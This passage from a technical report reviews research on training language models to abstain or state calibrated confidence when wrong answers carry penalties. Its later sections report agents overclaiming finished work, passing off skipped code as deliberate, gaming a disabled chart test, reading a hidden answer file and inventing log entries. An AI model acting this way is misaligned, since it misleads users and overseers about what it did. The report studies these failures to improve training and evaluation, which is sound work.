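On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything, which scores 0. Training had failed to find a better policy: the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged +0.56 points per puzzle when each error deducted 20. A perfectly cautious model might also abstain on everything if it could never be sure enough of its answers.

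Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. In their simplified setup, the model has a general tendency to answer that applies to all questions. If answering everything loses points on average, training lowers this tendency, even for questions the model can solve. Once the model rarely answers, it rarely earns the rewards that would teach it to answer again.

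The failure is easy to miss because the average reward rises from below 0 toward 0, which looks like progress. Many developers add a term to the reward, called the "KL anchor" in the paper's title, to keep a model close to its original behavior. Che and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the anchor's effect weakens along with the reward signal, so it can't bring the model back. In an experiment with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, within ten training steps the model stopped answering questions it could still solve.

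The medical model trained with a penalty of 10 also abstained on more than 99% of questions, but that may have been close to the right policy. The threshold was 91%, and no version of the model got more than 87% of its answers right. To check whether a model is abstaining too much, a developer can make it answer a sample of questions and state its confidence in each answer. If its most confident answers are right more often than the threshold requires, the model should have given them.

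### One model told the penalty in its prompt

If each model is trained with one fixed penalty, serving groups of users who need different penalties requires several models. It would be simpler to train one model on many penalties, state the current penalty in each prompt, and let the model adjust how readily it guesses. *Honesty over Accuracy* found that existing models rarely adjusted when asked to, and tried to train the ability.

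One model was trained with a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10, picked at random for each MATH problem, stated in the prompt and used in the reward. It abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate moved by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with a range of 34 points across the separately trained models. Another model, trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the one whose prompts stated the penalty.

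The paper's explanation is that training treated the changing penalties partly as noise. If a model ignores the stated penalty, its average reward is

(share right) − 3.6 × (share wrong),

which is exactly what it would be with a fixed penalty of 3.6. A model can therefore do fairly well by learning a single policy for the average penalty. It would gain more by learning a different policy for each one, but that is harder, and neural networks tend to learn simple rules first.

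This is a serious problem if a model should take checkability into account. A penalty of 3.6 implies a confidence threshold of 78%, which is far too strict for the lawyers who check every citation, for whom the threshold should be 5%, and too lax for those who check none, for whom it should be 90%.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had encountered the same difficulty in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They stated a threshold t between 0 and 1 in each prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t). The model's abstention rate hardly changed with t, and the model abstained too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

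*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) reported the first single model that clearly followed a stated threshold. It traced the earlier failure partly to GRPO, a popular training method that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain and one is wrong. The wrong answer's advantage is then −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor as the wrong answer's distance from the group's mean reward. The size of the penalty affects the update only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

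He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation and gradually shrank the rewards and penalties for strict thresholds during training. At t = 0.9, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 9 at the start, but by the end a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. The ratio stays the same, so the threshold does too. The large early penalties teach the model to abstain, and the smaller later ones keep questions with strict thresholds from dominating the updates.

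As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. The threshold does control how readily the model guesses, but 81% is well short of the 90% set in the prompt. With the matching penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, answers that are right 81% of the time lose 0.9 points each on average, so a user who doesn't check them would be better off with no answers.

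*Honesty over Accuracy* used a training method that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so this step can't explain its weak result. The stronger result from He and colleagues may be due to their reward schedule or to their larger and more varied set of training questions.

The same division can also cause problems when a developer trains a separate model for each penalty. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining in the TruthRL method, which uses GRPO. When an abstention scored the same as an error (−1), the model answered nearly everything. When the abstention reward rose to −0.9, which implies a threshold of 5%, the model answered far fewer questions. Raising the reward further to 0 changed little. This pattern fits the explanation that the division hides the size of the difference between an abstention and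 an error, so even a tiny difference has a large effect.

### Training the confidence figure instead

Another approach is to train the model to state an accurate confidence with every answer, and let the developer's own software apply the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence p. A right answer earns

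1 − (1 − p)²,

and a wrong one earns −p². The squared terms come from the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts.

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right. If the model states 40%, it earns 0.4 × 0.64 − 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.16 on average. If it states 85%, it earns about −0.04. Stating the true chance always gives the highest average reward, which is the square of that chance. An answer with a 60% chance of being right can therefore earn 0.36 on average, so the model does best by finding the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's chance accurately.

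Some other ways of scoring confidence don't have both properties. If the reward uses the logarithm of the stated probability instead of the squared terms, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model gives it 0% confidence. The model would then get a higher reward for the obviously wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. RLCR cut the calibration error to 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for ordinary training, and accuracy was about the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, RLCR's error was 21 points, compared with 46 for ordinary training and 40 for the untrained model. This is a large improvement, but the error is still too big for a developer to use the model's stated confidence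 without adjustment.

The extra accuracy requires longer responses. The model wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating its confidence, which raised the average response from 92 tokens to 249. Leaving out the analysis cut the average to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error from 3 to 9 points.

After their model failed to follow stated thresholds, Wu and colleagues had it state a confidence and calculated the reward it would earn at every threshold from 0 to 1. Averaging these rewards gives exactly the RLCR formula. Training a model to state its confidence accurately therefore prepares it for all thresholds, without requiring it to learn a different policy for each.

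Wu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 3 points on the 2024 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 22 after ordinary training, and its accuracy was slightly higher. They also tested the model on the factual questions of SimpleQA, where its confidence ranked answers better than before training, with an AUROC of 0.70 instead of 0.56. They concluded that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects, but the calibration error on SimpleQA was still 46 points, so a developer would have to recalibrate the model's confidence scores before using them on factual questions.

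They also trained a version that attaches a confidence to each step of its solution, although the reward depended only on the final answer. The confidence in the whole solution was the lowest confidence given to any step, so the model had to find its weakest step to score well. Training raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 to 0.79. A similar method might help a model give separate confidence figures for the claims in a medical reply, only some of which a patient can check.

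*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more directly trains a model's confidence figures for use with a cutoff. It sets several limits on the share of wrong answers and, for each one, finds the cutoff that lets the model answer the most questions while staying within that limit. It then rewards the model for giving right answers confidence above the cutoff and wrong answers confidence below it.

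Che and colleagues also recommend training the model to state its confidence, then applying the threshold for answering after training. Because the model has to answer every question during training, it keeps learning which ones it can solve and can't learn to abstain on all of them.

*Honesty over Accuracy* compared an RLCR model with its own fixed-penalty models on the MATH problems. The RLCR model answered whenever its stated confidence reached the threshold for the penalty. With no penalty, the two approaches scored about the same. The fixed-penalty models scored 1.5 to 4.4 points higher per 100 problems at penalties of 1 to 5, and 18.6 points higher at a penalty of 10.

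About a third of that last gap comes from the choice of cutoff. With a penalty of 10, the RLCR model scored about 17 at the cutoff of 91%, where it got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong, and about 23 at a cutoff of 83%, where it got 80.9% right and 5.8% wrong. A developer who tested several cutoffs on held-out questions would have chosen the lower one. The rest of the gap suggests that training for one strict penalty has an advantage. A cutoff of 67% gave almost the same results as one of 83%, so the model must rarely have stated a confidence between those figures, which limits how finely any cutoff can divide its answers.

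### Cascades from cautious to bold models

A developer who has trained several fixed-penalty models can also run them as a *cascade*. The most cautious model tries the question first. If it abstains, the question goes to the next most cautious model, and so on until one answers. The table shows the results on MATH. The second and third columns are derived from the paper's totals.

| Model (training penalty) | Share of all problems it answered | Share of those answers that were right | Total right so far | Total wrong so far | Average number of models run |
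|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.6% | 96% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 22.4% | 88% | 82.6% | 5.4% | 1.34 |
| 2 | 4.9% | 83% | 86.7% | 6.2% | 1.46 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 75% | 88.5% | 6.9% | 1.53 |
| 0 | 4.5% | 32% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 1.58 |

How far to trust an answer depends on which model gave it, so a developer can treat the third column as a confidence figure and stop the cascade where it falls below the user's threshold. Someone who won't check answers and needs 90% confidence should get them only from the first model, while someone with a threshold of 50% should get them from the first four. A user with a quick, reliable check and a threshold of 5% should get answers from all five, since even the last model's answers are right about a third of the time.

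Even when the cascade stops at the best point for a given penalty, it scores only 1.5 points per 100 problems more, at most, than the single model trained for that penalty. Its main benefit is showing which model answered. Asking the unpenalized model 16 times and taking the most common answer got 91.1% right, slightly more than the full cascade, but took ten times as many runs.

A developer can also ask one model the same question repeatedly until it answers. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 1 got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5% when asked once. With up to 64 tries, it got 92.5% right and abstained on 0.5%, so wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%. About 79% of the extra answers were right, compared with 96% of first-try answers. Users who press "retry" after an "I don't know" get the same effect without realizing it. For answers that nobody will check, the system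 should record that it abstained instead of trying again.

### What each option costs

A developer who serves users with different ways of checking has four main options.

| Option | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One model per penalty | A training run and a deployed model for each penalty | Gives no probability with its answers |
| Cascade of those models | The same, plus extra runs and a longer wait on hard questions | Small gain in score over a single well-chosen model |
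| One model told the penalty | One longer training run, then tests at every penalty | May respond too weakly or miss strict targets |
| Stated confidence with an external cutoff | One training run, longer responses, and graded questions from each domain | Loses useful answers at strict thresholds |

Training a separate model for each penalty is practical when the models are small. Each of the five medical models took between 21.5 and 33 hours on one graphics processor, or the equivalent spread over several. A large model takes far more computing, and the developer has to repeat the training whenever a better base model comes out. But not every penalty needs its own model. On MATH, the model trained with a penalty of 2 came within 1 point per 100 problems of the best model at penalties of 1, 2 and 5, so three models could have replaced the five.

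For most developers with several groups of users, stated confidence with an external cutoff is the best starting point, because the cutoff is separate from the confidence estimate and easy to adjust. If a survey shows that half of the lawyers have stopped looking up citations, the developer can raise the cutoff the same day, but would have to replace a model trained for a fixed penalty. Developers who can't retrain the answering model can get much of the same benefit from a separately trained selector.

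A fixed-penalty model is worth adding when many users need answers they won't check, since its advantage over stated confidence was largest there. The developer can measure how often its answers are right in each domain and show users that figure. A model that follows a penalty in its prompt would be simpler than either, but it should not replace an external cutoff until tests show that it meets strict thresholds as well as lenient ones.

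All four options need thousands of training questions that a program can grade, but answers that users find hard to check are often hard for the developer to grade too.

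## Extending caution to answers that nobody can grade cheaply

Caution is worth most when nobody will notice an error. But if the developer doesn't notice it either, training can't penalize it.

Suppose a company asks whether a contract clause is valid under Brazilian law, and the correct answer is no. During training, the model gives two responses. One is that the clause is valid, with plausible reasons. The other is "I am not sure, so ask a Brazilian lawyer." A grader who knows no Brazilian law can judge only how the responses look, so the confident answer gets a score of 1 and the honest one gets 0. Training then makes the confident answer more likely, although a user who acts on it loses 9 points if λ is 9. A larger penalty for errors would not help, because this grader never applies it.

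Most graders catch some errors. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and a share m of the wrong ones, and deducts 9 points for each error it catches. A wrong answer then earns m − 9(1 − m) on average, and answering pays in training when

p > (9 − 10m)/(10 − 10m).

The table compares this threshold with the one that suits users who check every answer, miss the same share of errors as the grader, and spend 0.05 on each check.

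| Errors missed | Confidence that users need | Confidence at which answering pays in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 89% |
| 50% | 83% | 80% |
| 80% | 88% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% |

As the grader misses more errors, training makes the model more willing to guess, even though users need it to be more cautious. If the grader misses 90% of errors, the developer could restore a 90% confidence threshold by deducting 99 points for each error the grader catches. But the developer would have to know the miss rate, which may rise during training. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained on human approval is left mainly with the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

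### Grading by appearance

Many developers train models with a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers by how much people would prefer them. It should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer contained a hedge, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

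A correction based on how the reward models internally represent uncertainty reduced this bias in all of them. Afterwards, they favored plain answers on questions where they could already pick out the right answer, and hedged answers where they couldn't.

Users may share some of the reward models' preference for decisive answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) answers this objection by arguing that a model can flag one doubtful date or line of code without hedging the whole response.

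Confident language also raises AI judges' ratings. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a database showed whether the AI agent had done what the customer asked. Some agents announced a refund that the database had no record of. Judges rated conversations with confident closing language about 0.3 higher for completeness on a 0-to-1 scale, regardless of the outcome. No judge separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task specification. A simple classifier based on word patterns, trained on conversations with known outcomes, reached 0.83 on new tasks.

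Judging work by how the output looks is reliable when success is visible there. One task in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) called for a web page that met five requirements, such as having an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. An AI judge that saw only the page correctly judged whether each round of work had helped, but the agent doing the work still approved all of its own rounds.

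### Agents that oversell their work

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described models that may have learned from this kind of grading. Greenblatt had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects. The models often skipped parts of a task, played down problems and reported that they had finished. They almost never expressed doubt about the quality of their work. These faults were most common on tasks that a program couldn't easily check.

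In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks in parallel. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed, and the model described the leftover code in its summary as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it said no.

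Greenblatt suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where failure would be obvious and not mentioning that they had skipped them. A curation notice on the forum LessWrong makes the general argument that training can't favor real success over apparent success if the grader can't tell them apart, and that apparent success usually takes less work.

This account is one experienced user's testimony, and its explanation of the cause is a guess. Greenblatt acknowledges that running agents unsupervised on very hard tasks makes the problem more common and more visible, and that some failures may reflect a lack of ability. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) independently describes research agents that reported success despite clear failures, and also suggests training on human approval as a possible cause.

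An AI company employee replied under Greenblatt's post that the models follow crude learned habits and are not strategically hiding mistakes, since they generally admit them when asked. The employee still concluded that the behavior was more common than they had thought. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that it would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about the result.

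Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues measured this behavior in twelve newer models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They asked agents to review sets of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service, and checked the record of each run to see what the agent had opened. A file counted as read if the agent had seen one distinctive line of it, but agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent claimed to have covered everything in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%.

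Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was unfinished.

These rates come from deliberately demanding tasks, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. Serious cases are much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8% of real coding sessions from a public dataset, where "severe" covers only cases that were blatant or had major consequences.

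The rate of overclaiming also varies widely between models. In *K-Bench* (2026), which uses real requests from scientists, judges marked 31.4% of assessments for overclaiming. Two systems were below 10% and two others above 44% on the same tasks, so a high rate isn't inevitable for current models.

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. Graders may have rewarded reports that merely looked complete. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so nothing in training separated doing the work from claiming to have done it. In the second case, even a perfect grader would not have prevented the problem without harder training tasks.

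### Training on answers that can be graded

A developer can train caution on questions with known answers and hope that it carries over to the rest. Some evidence shows transfer between gradable tasks. Wei and colleagues trained a model to abstain on factual questions, and the model also gave fewer wrong answers to school math problems without losing accuracy. Other confidence methods transferred less well. Wu and colleagues' math-trained model was still badly overconfident on factual questions, and the selector trained on TriviaQA lost points on a second set of trivia.

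Training agents to admit failure also seems to have carried over only partly to other tasks. OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI released later, and 93.6% of the reviews that the models left incomplete were misleading. Nobody can tell whether the training helped somewhat without testing a version that lacked it. But the review tasks were tedious rather than impossible, so learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it stopped early.

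Training should therefore include long, tedious tasks where finishing takes much more effort than claiming to have finished, and where the developer can tell whether the system actually finished.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that a developer can't measure transfer to a task without some way to grade that task. Good performance on writing is weak evidence of transfer, because people can judge writing fairly reliably and developers can train on their judgments. The researchers suggest experiments with questions that experts can grade easily but other people can't. A developer could train a model's caution without expert grades, then have Brazilian lawyers grade its answers about Brazilian contracts. This would show whether caution carries over to questions that the usual graders can't judge, but not whether it carries over to questions that the lawyers can't judge either.

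### Paying experts to grade a sample

If experts can grade the answers, a developer can pay them to grade a random sample. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 an hour and takes 15 minutes per answer, so each grade costs $50. Recalibrating a model's confidence with 500 graded answers, as Terven and colleagues did for trivia, would cost $25,000. Their selector needed 8,000 graded answers, which would cost $400,000. When grading is expensive, a developer should usually start by recalibrating.

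*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports that a two-stage training method substantially improved stated confidence with few graded answers. The study used short factual questions, so the result is encouraging but doesn't show that the method works for legal opinions or research reports.

If the developer uses the sample's grades as rewards in training, answers outside the sample should receive neither a reward nor a penalty. Suppose instead that experts grade 5% of answers and a grader that judges by appearance gives the rest 1 point each. A convincing wrong answer then earns a point 19 times out of 20, so the developer would have to deduct 199 points each time an expert catches one to bring the average score for such answers down to −9. Such rare, huge penalties would make training erratic. Leaving out the answers that experts didn't grade keeps the penalty at 9,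 although the model learns from far fewer examples.

Expert grades are less useful when experts share a blind spot or disagree. On *K-Bench*, at least one of three judges flagged 54.4% of runs for overclaiming, but all three flagged only 12.9%, even though they used the same rubric. When grades vary this much, a developer should have several people grade each answer and record how much they disagree, because a confidence figure trained on one person's grades would only predict that person's approval.

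### Waiting for outcomes

Some answers, such as business strategy advice, become easier to grade with time. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggests that the AI system could offer to check back with the user after a few weeks, which would give the developer useful training data. This is reasonable, but the commenter offers no evidence that it works.

Outcomes are also noisy, so the developer needs many similar cases. By the time the results arrive, a newer model may have replaced the one that gave the advice. The developer can still use the results to write test questions for the new model.

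Developers can sometimes avoid the wait by using cases whose outcomes are already known. Bowkis and colleagues propose using research projects that finished after the model's training data ends, so that the researchers know the results but the model doesn't. A developer could give the model the notes from halfway through a project, ask what the final experiments would find, and score its answer and confidence the same day.

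Greenblatt warns that rewarding real-world outcomes could teach future models to hide their mistakes for longer, or to tamper with the records that determine their reward. The developer should therefore get the results from a source the model can't edit.

### Splitting an answer into checkable parts

An answer that nobody can grade as a whole may contain claims that a program can check. "I reviewed all 40 files and found no security problems" contains two claims. It is hard to establish whether the code is secure, but the record of the run shows which files the agent opened. Smyth and colleagues used such records to catch false reports without judging the quality of the review. A developer could deduct points for such reports in training even without a security expert.

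Splitting a question into parts helps less when the parts also require judgment, such as whether a Brazilian statute applies to a particular contract. Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting is still useful as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. They say it is an open question how often this holds for AI safety research, their main concern.

Combining the parts can also introduce errors. Suppose five studies support a conclusion, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If they were independent, the chance that all five mislead would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all five mislead whenever it is false, the chance that all five mislead is at least 10%. A system that treated the studies as independent could be more than 99% confident in the conclusion when it should be at most 90% confident.

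Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for supervising AI by splitting up tasks don't handle such shared errors well. They expect the problem to be worse for AI-written research, because copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes. A developer who splits up an answer should therefore list the assumptions that several parts share and have someone check those first.

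### Could a model learn to bluff where checks are weak?

A model needs to recognize when checking is weak to know when to be more cautious. But it could use the same information to work out where a bluff would succeed, and the table at the start of this section shows that grading answers by appearance would reward it for bluffing.

Some models already respond to checking in this way. In *Why do models task game*, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a chart program faster without changing how the charts looked, and to mark the work as ready only if it succeeded. The automatic test for altered charts was switched off. In one run, the model noticed this, reached the required speed by changing the charts' coloring, and marked the work as ready. The researchers replayed the run many times from just before that decision. When they added a message that the test was back on, the cheating disappeared, while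 a message that it was still off had little effect. This kind of cheating occurred in only 2 of 77 full runs, so the experiment shows that weak checking can cause it but not that it often does.

Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, cheated in a number-guessing game by reading the file that contained the answer. It cheated much less when told that a grader would review all its commands. When told that the grader would review only its log of guesses, it cheated about as often as before (45 of 94 runs, against 41 of 98) and invented log entries in 26 of those 45 runs.

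Advani's results fit this pattern too. False claims of success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The tasks differed in other ways, though, and Advani doesn't claim that the customer's check caused the lower share in telecom.

Some overclaiming isn't a calculated bluff. When noisy timings gave DeepSeek v4 Pro an excuse to believe that its program was fast enough, it marked unfinished work as ready in 73 of 96 replays with the test switched off and 55 of 57 with it switched back on. Many models also wrote misleading reports when their written reasoning showed no sign of a plan to mislead, so a developer can't rule out bluffing just by reading that reasoning.

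The same information can instead make a model more careful, if the grader used in training is stronger than the check described to the model. Suppose a developer has 10,000 questions with known answers. Half of the prompts say that the user will check the answer, and the other half say that nobody will. The developer grades both halves with the answer key, deducting 0.05 points per error in the first half and 9 in the second. The model then scores higher by abstaining when it is unsure and has been told that nobody will check. If the developer used a weak grader for the second half, to match the description, the model would score higher by bluffing.

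This training still relies on questions with known answers, so the model might learn to be careful only on questions of that kind. If experts also graded a random sample of its other answers, it would be harder for the model to predict which bluffs would go unchecked.

To settle the matter, a developer would need questions that look impossible to grade but aren't, such as the expert-only questions and recently finished research described above. They could compare the model's answers before and after the training, both with and without a promise that an expert will check them. If the trained model made confident errors more often without the promise, that would be evidence of bluffing. If it abstained more and made fewer errors than before, and its confidence was equally accurate with and without the promise, that would be evidence that the training had worked. Wei and colleagues and Wu and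 colleagues tested transfer only on questions with known answers, so their results don't settle the matter.

Until a model passes such a test, it is safer not to describe the users' checks in its prompt. The model can output its confidence, and separate software calibrated on expert-graded samples can apply the stricter threshold. The model may still infer from a request how closely someone will check the answer, so the expert-graded samples should include many requests whose answers seem unlikely to be checked closely.

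## Testing whether behavior adapts to the checking setting

Before telling a model in a prompt how users check its answers, a developer needs to know how the model will respond. The closest published experiments test a simpler case. They show how well models adjust when the prompt states how many points a wrong answer loses.

### Ten models that kept answering

Wang and colleagues built RiskEval, a test in which each prompt states that a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses λ and "ABSTAIN" scores 0, then asks for the model's best answer and a numeric confidence. Only λ changes, from 0.1 to 100. The prompt doesn't give the threshold λ/(1 + λ), so the model has to work it out. The researchers tested ten models on questions from HLE, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

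Two of the measures compare each decision with the model's own stated confidence. *Policy consistency* is the share of questions on which the model does what its confidence implies. *Regret* is the number of points it should expect to lose by doing otherwise.

Suppose λ is 10, so the threshold is 91%, and a model answers a question with 60% confidence. At that confidence, the answer's expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 points. The model should have abstained, so its decision is inconsistent and the regret is 3.4. Dividing by 1 + λ gives a normalized regret of 0.31, which is the distance between 60% and 91%. With λ = 1, the same answer would have been consistent, with no regret.

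Abstention rates barely moved between the lowest penalty and the highest. On GPQA Diamond with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini answered or abstained as its confidence implied on only 16% of questions, and GPT-5-nano on 0.5%. Their reported confidence averaged 86% and 68%, respectively, but both usually answered anyway. Adding an instruction to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if it was too low, made almost no difference.

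Neither measure shows whether the stated confidence is accurate. On HLE with high penalties, Qwen3-Next had the lowest normalized regret of the ten models (0.025) because its stated confidence averaged 94%, but its calibration error was 82 percentage points. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have perfect consistency and no regret, so both measures need to be read alongside the actual score.

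Wang and colleagues also applied the threshold themselves to each model's stated confidence, as described earlier for HLE. On GPQA Diamond with penalties of 10 or more, this raised all ten scores, but the best were only about 0, which a model could get by never answering. The rule was more clearly useful when they averaged over all penalties, with GPT-5-mini's score, divided by 1 + λ, rising from 0.25 to 0.32.

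The external rule can also lower the score of an underconfident model. GPT-5-nano got roughly 97% of the school math problems right but stated an average confidence of 81%. The rule withheld some of the model's correct answers, and the score fell from 0.434 to 0.425.

### A sweep of 11 models

*Honesty over Accuracy* reports a similar test of 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompts stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100, or no scoring at all. Prompts with a penalty also told the model to maximize its expected reward. The models could always answer "I don't know", which was listed as a fifth option on multiple-choice questions.

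No model chose "I don't know" in any of about 70,000 responses to 1,273 medical exam questions. Between 6% and 36% of the answers were wrong. Even a model with 6% wrong would lose an average of about half a point per question with a penalty of 25 points per wrong answer, and about 5 points with a penalty of 100.

The models also rarely abstained on school math. In one example with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 identified a problem about two salaries as ambiguous and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest response, but then gave a wrong number.

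Some models did abstain more on graduate-level science questions when the scoring included a penalty. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated scoring to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. The paper suggests that models recognize their uncertainty more easily on harder questions. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the models in RiskEval hardly changed their behavior on HLE, which is even harder.

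### Paying a model to abstain

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve decisions by changing only the prompt. They ask the model for a numeric confidence, tell it the points for each outcome, and add five short principles about truthfulness, humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4, so answering scores better on average only when the chance of being right is above 70%.

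The I-CALM experiments used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. The last column of the table shows the results when the developer instead asks only for an answer and a confidence, then releases the most confident answers until coverage matches I-CALM's.

| Model | Coverage, plain question | Selective risk, plain question | Coverage, I-CALM | Selective risk, I-CALM | Selective risk, confidence filter |
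|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 53.3% | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 44.4% | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.3% | 68.3% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

I-CALM made all three models more selective. Compared with the confidence filter, it was clearly better for Llama, about the same for Gemini and worse for GPT-5 mini. Zong and colleagues report that its abstentions targeted errors 28.7% better than the filter's on average, but most of that improvement comes from Llama.

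None of the three models abstained often enough for the points it was offered. GPT-5 mini earned about 0.34 points per question, up from about −0.05 with the plain question, but it would have earned 0.40 by saying "I don't know" every time. Gemini would have earned about 0.37 and Llama 0.21.

Zong and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while holding the penalty at 1. The next table shows the results without the five principles.

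| Reward for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | GPT-5 mini, coverage | GPT-4o mini, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 50% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 62.2% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% | 62.1% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% | 62.0% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 61.2% |

Mentioning a reward for abstaining made both models abstain more, but the size of the reward had little effect. GPT-5 mini's coverage fell by 16 percentage points when the prompt offered a reward, and by only 4 more as larger rewards raised the implied confidence threshold from 60% to 90%. The size of the penalty had even less effect. With the reward at 0.4, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have raised the threshold from 70% to 99.4%, but coverage stayed at about 69%.

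An extreme reward had a larger effect. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, the best policy was to abstain on every question, but GPT-5 mini still answered roughly 43% of them.

### Why the results differ

In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues described earlier, four frontier models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. The experiments differ in several ways.

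| Experiment | Models | Questions | Scoring in the prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ten, many of them small or low-cost | Science, school math, HLE | Penalty for errors, 0 for abstaining | Almost none |
| *Honesty over Accuracy* | 11, mostly from 2024 and 2025 | Science, school math, medicine | Penalty for errors, 0 for abstaining | None on medicine, some on science |
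| Zong and colleagues, reward varied | GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini | Obscure facts | Penalty for errors, reward for abstaining | To the presence of a reward more than its size |
| Kalai and colleagues | Four frontier models | Short factual questions | Partial credit for abstaining | More abstention at higher thresholds, but not enough |

Wording probably explains much of the difference. The reward experiment is the best evidence, because it used the same models and questions and changed only the points on offer. GPT-5-mini's behavior in other tests also fits this explanation. In RiskEval, where the prompt requested its "best answer", it kept answering at a penalty of 100. In a separate test by Kalai and colleagues, it abstained on 63.2% of factual questions when the prompt gave no scoring rule. When told that errors carried no penalty and that it should guess, it abstained on only 1.5%, so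 a plain instruction can change its behavior drastically.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which studies stated scoring rules in open models, cites other results that point the same way. In one, an instruction to abstain affected behavior more than the size of the penalty did. In another, models abstained too often when true-or-false questions included an "Unknown" option. The paper also describes an experiment in which models were better at deciding whether to answer when they made that decision separately from answering, or when they worked through the answer, their confidence and the expected value in turn.

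The subject also matters, since the same 11 models behaved differently on medicine than on science with nearly the same prompt. More capable models may also follow a stated threshold better, but the frontier models and the smaller ones received different prompts and questions, so we can't tell from these experiments.

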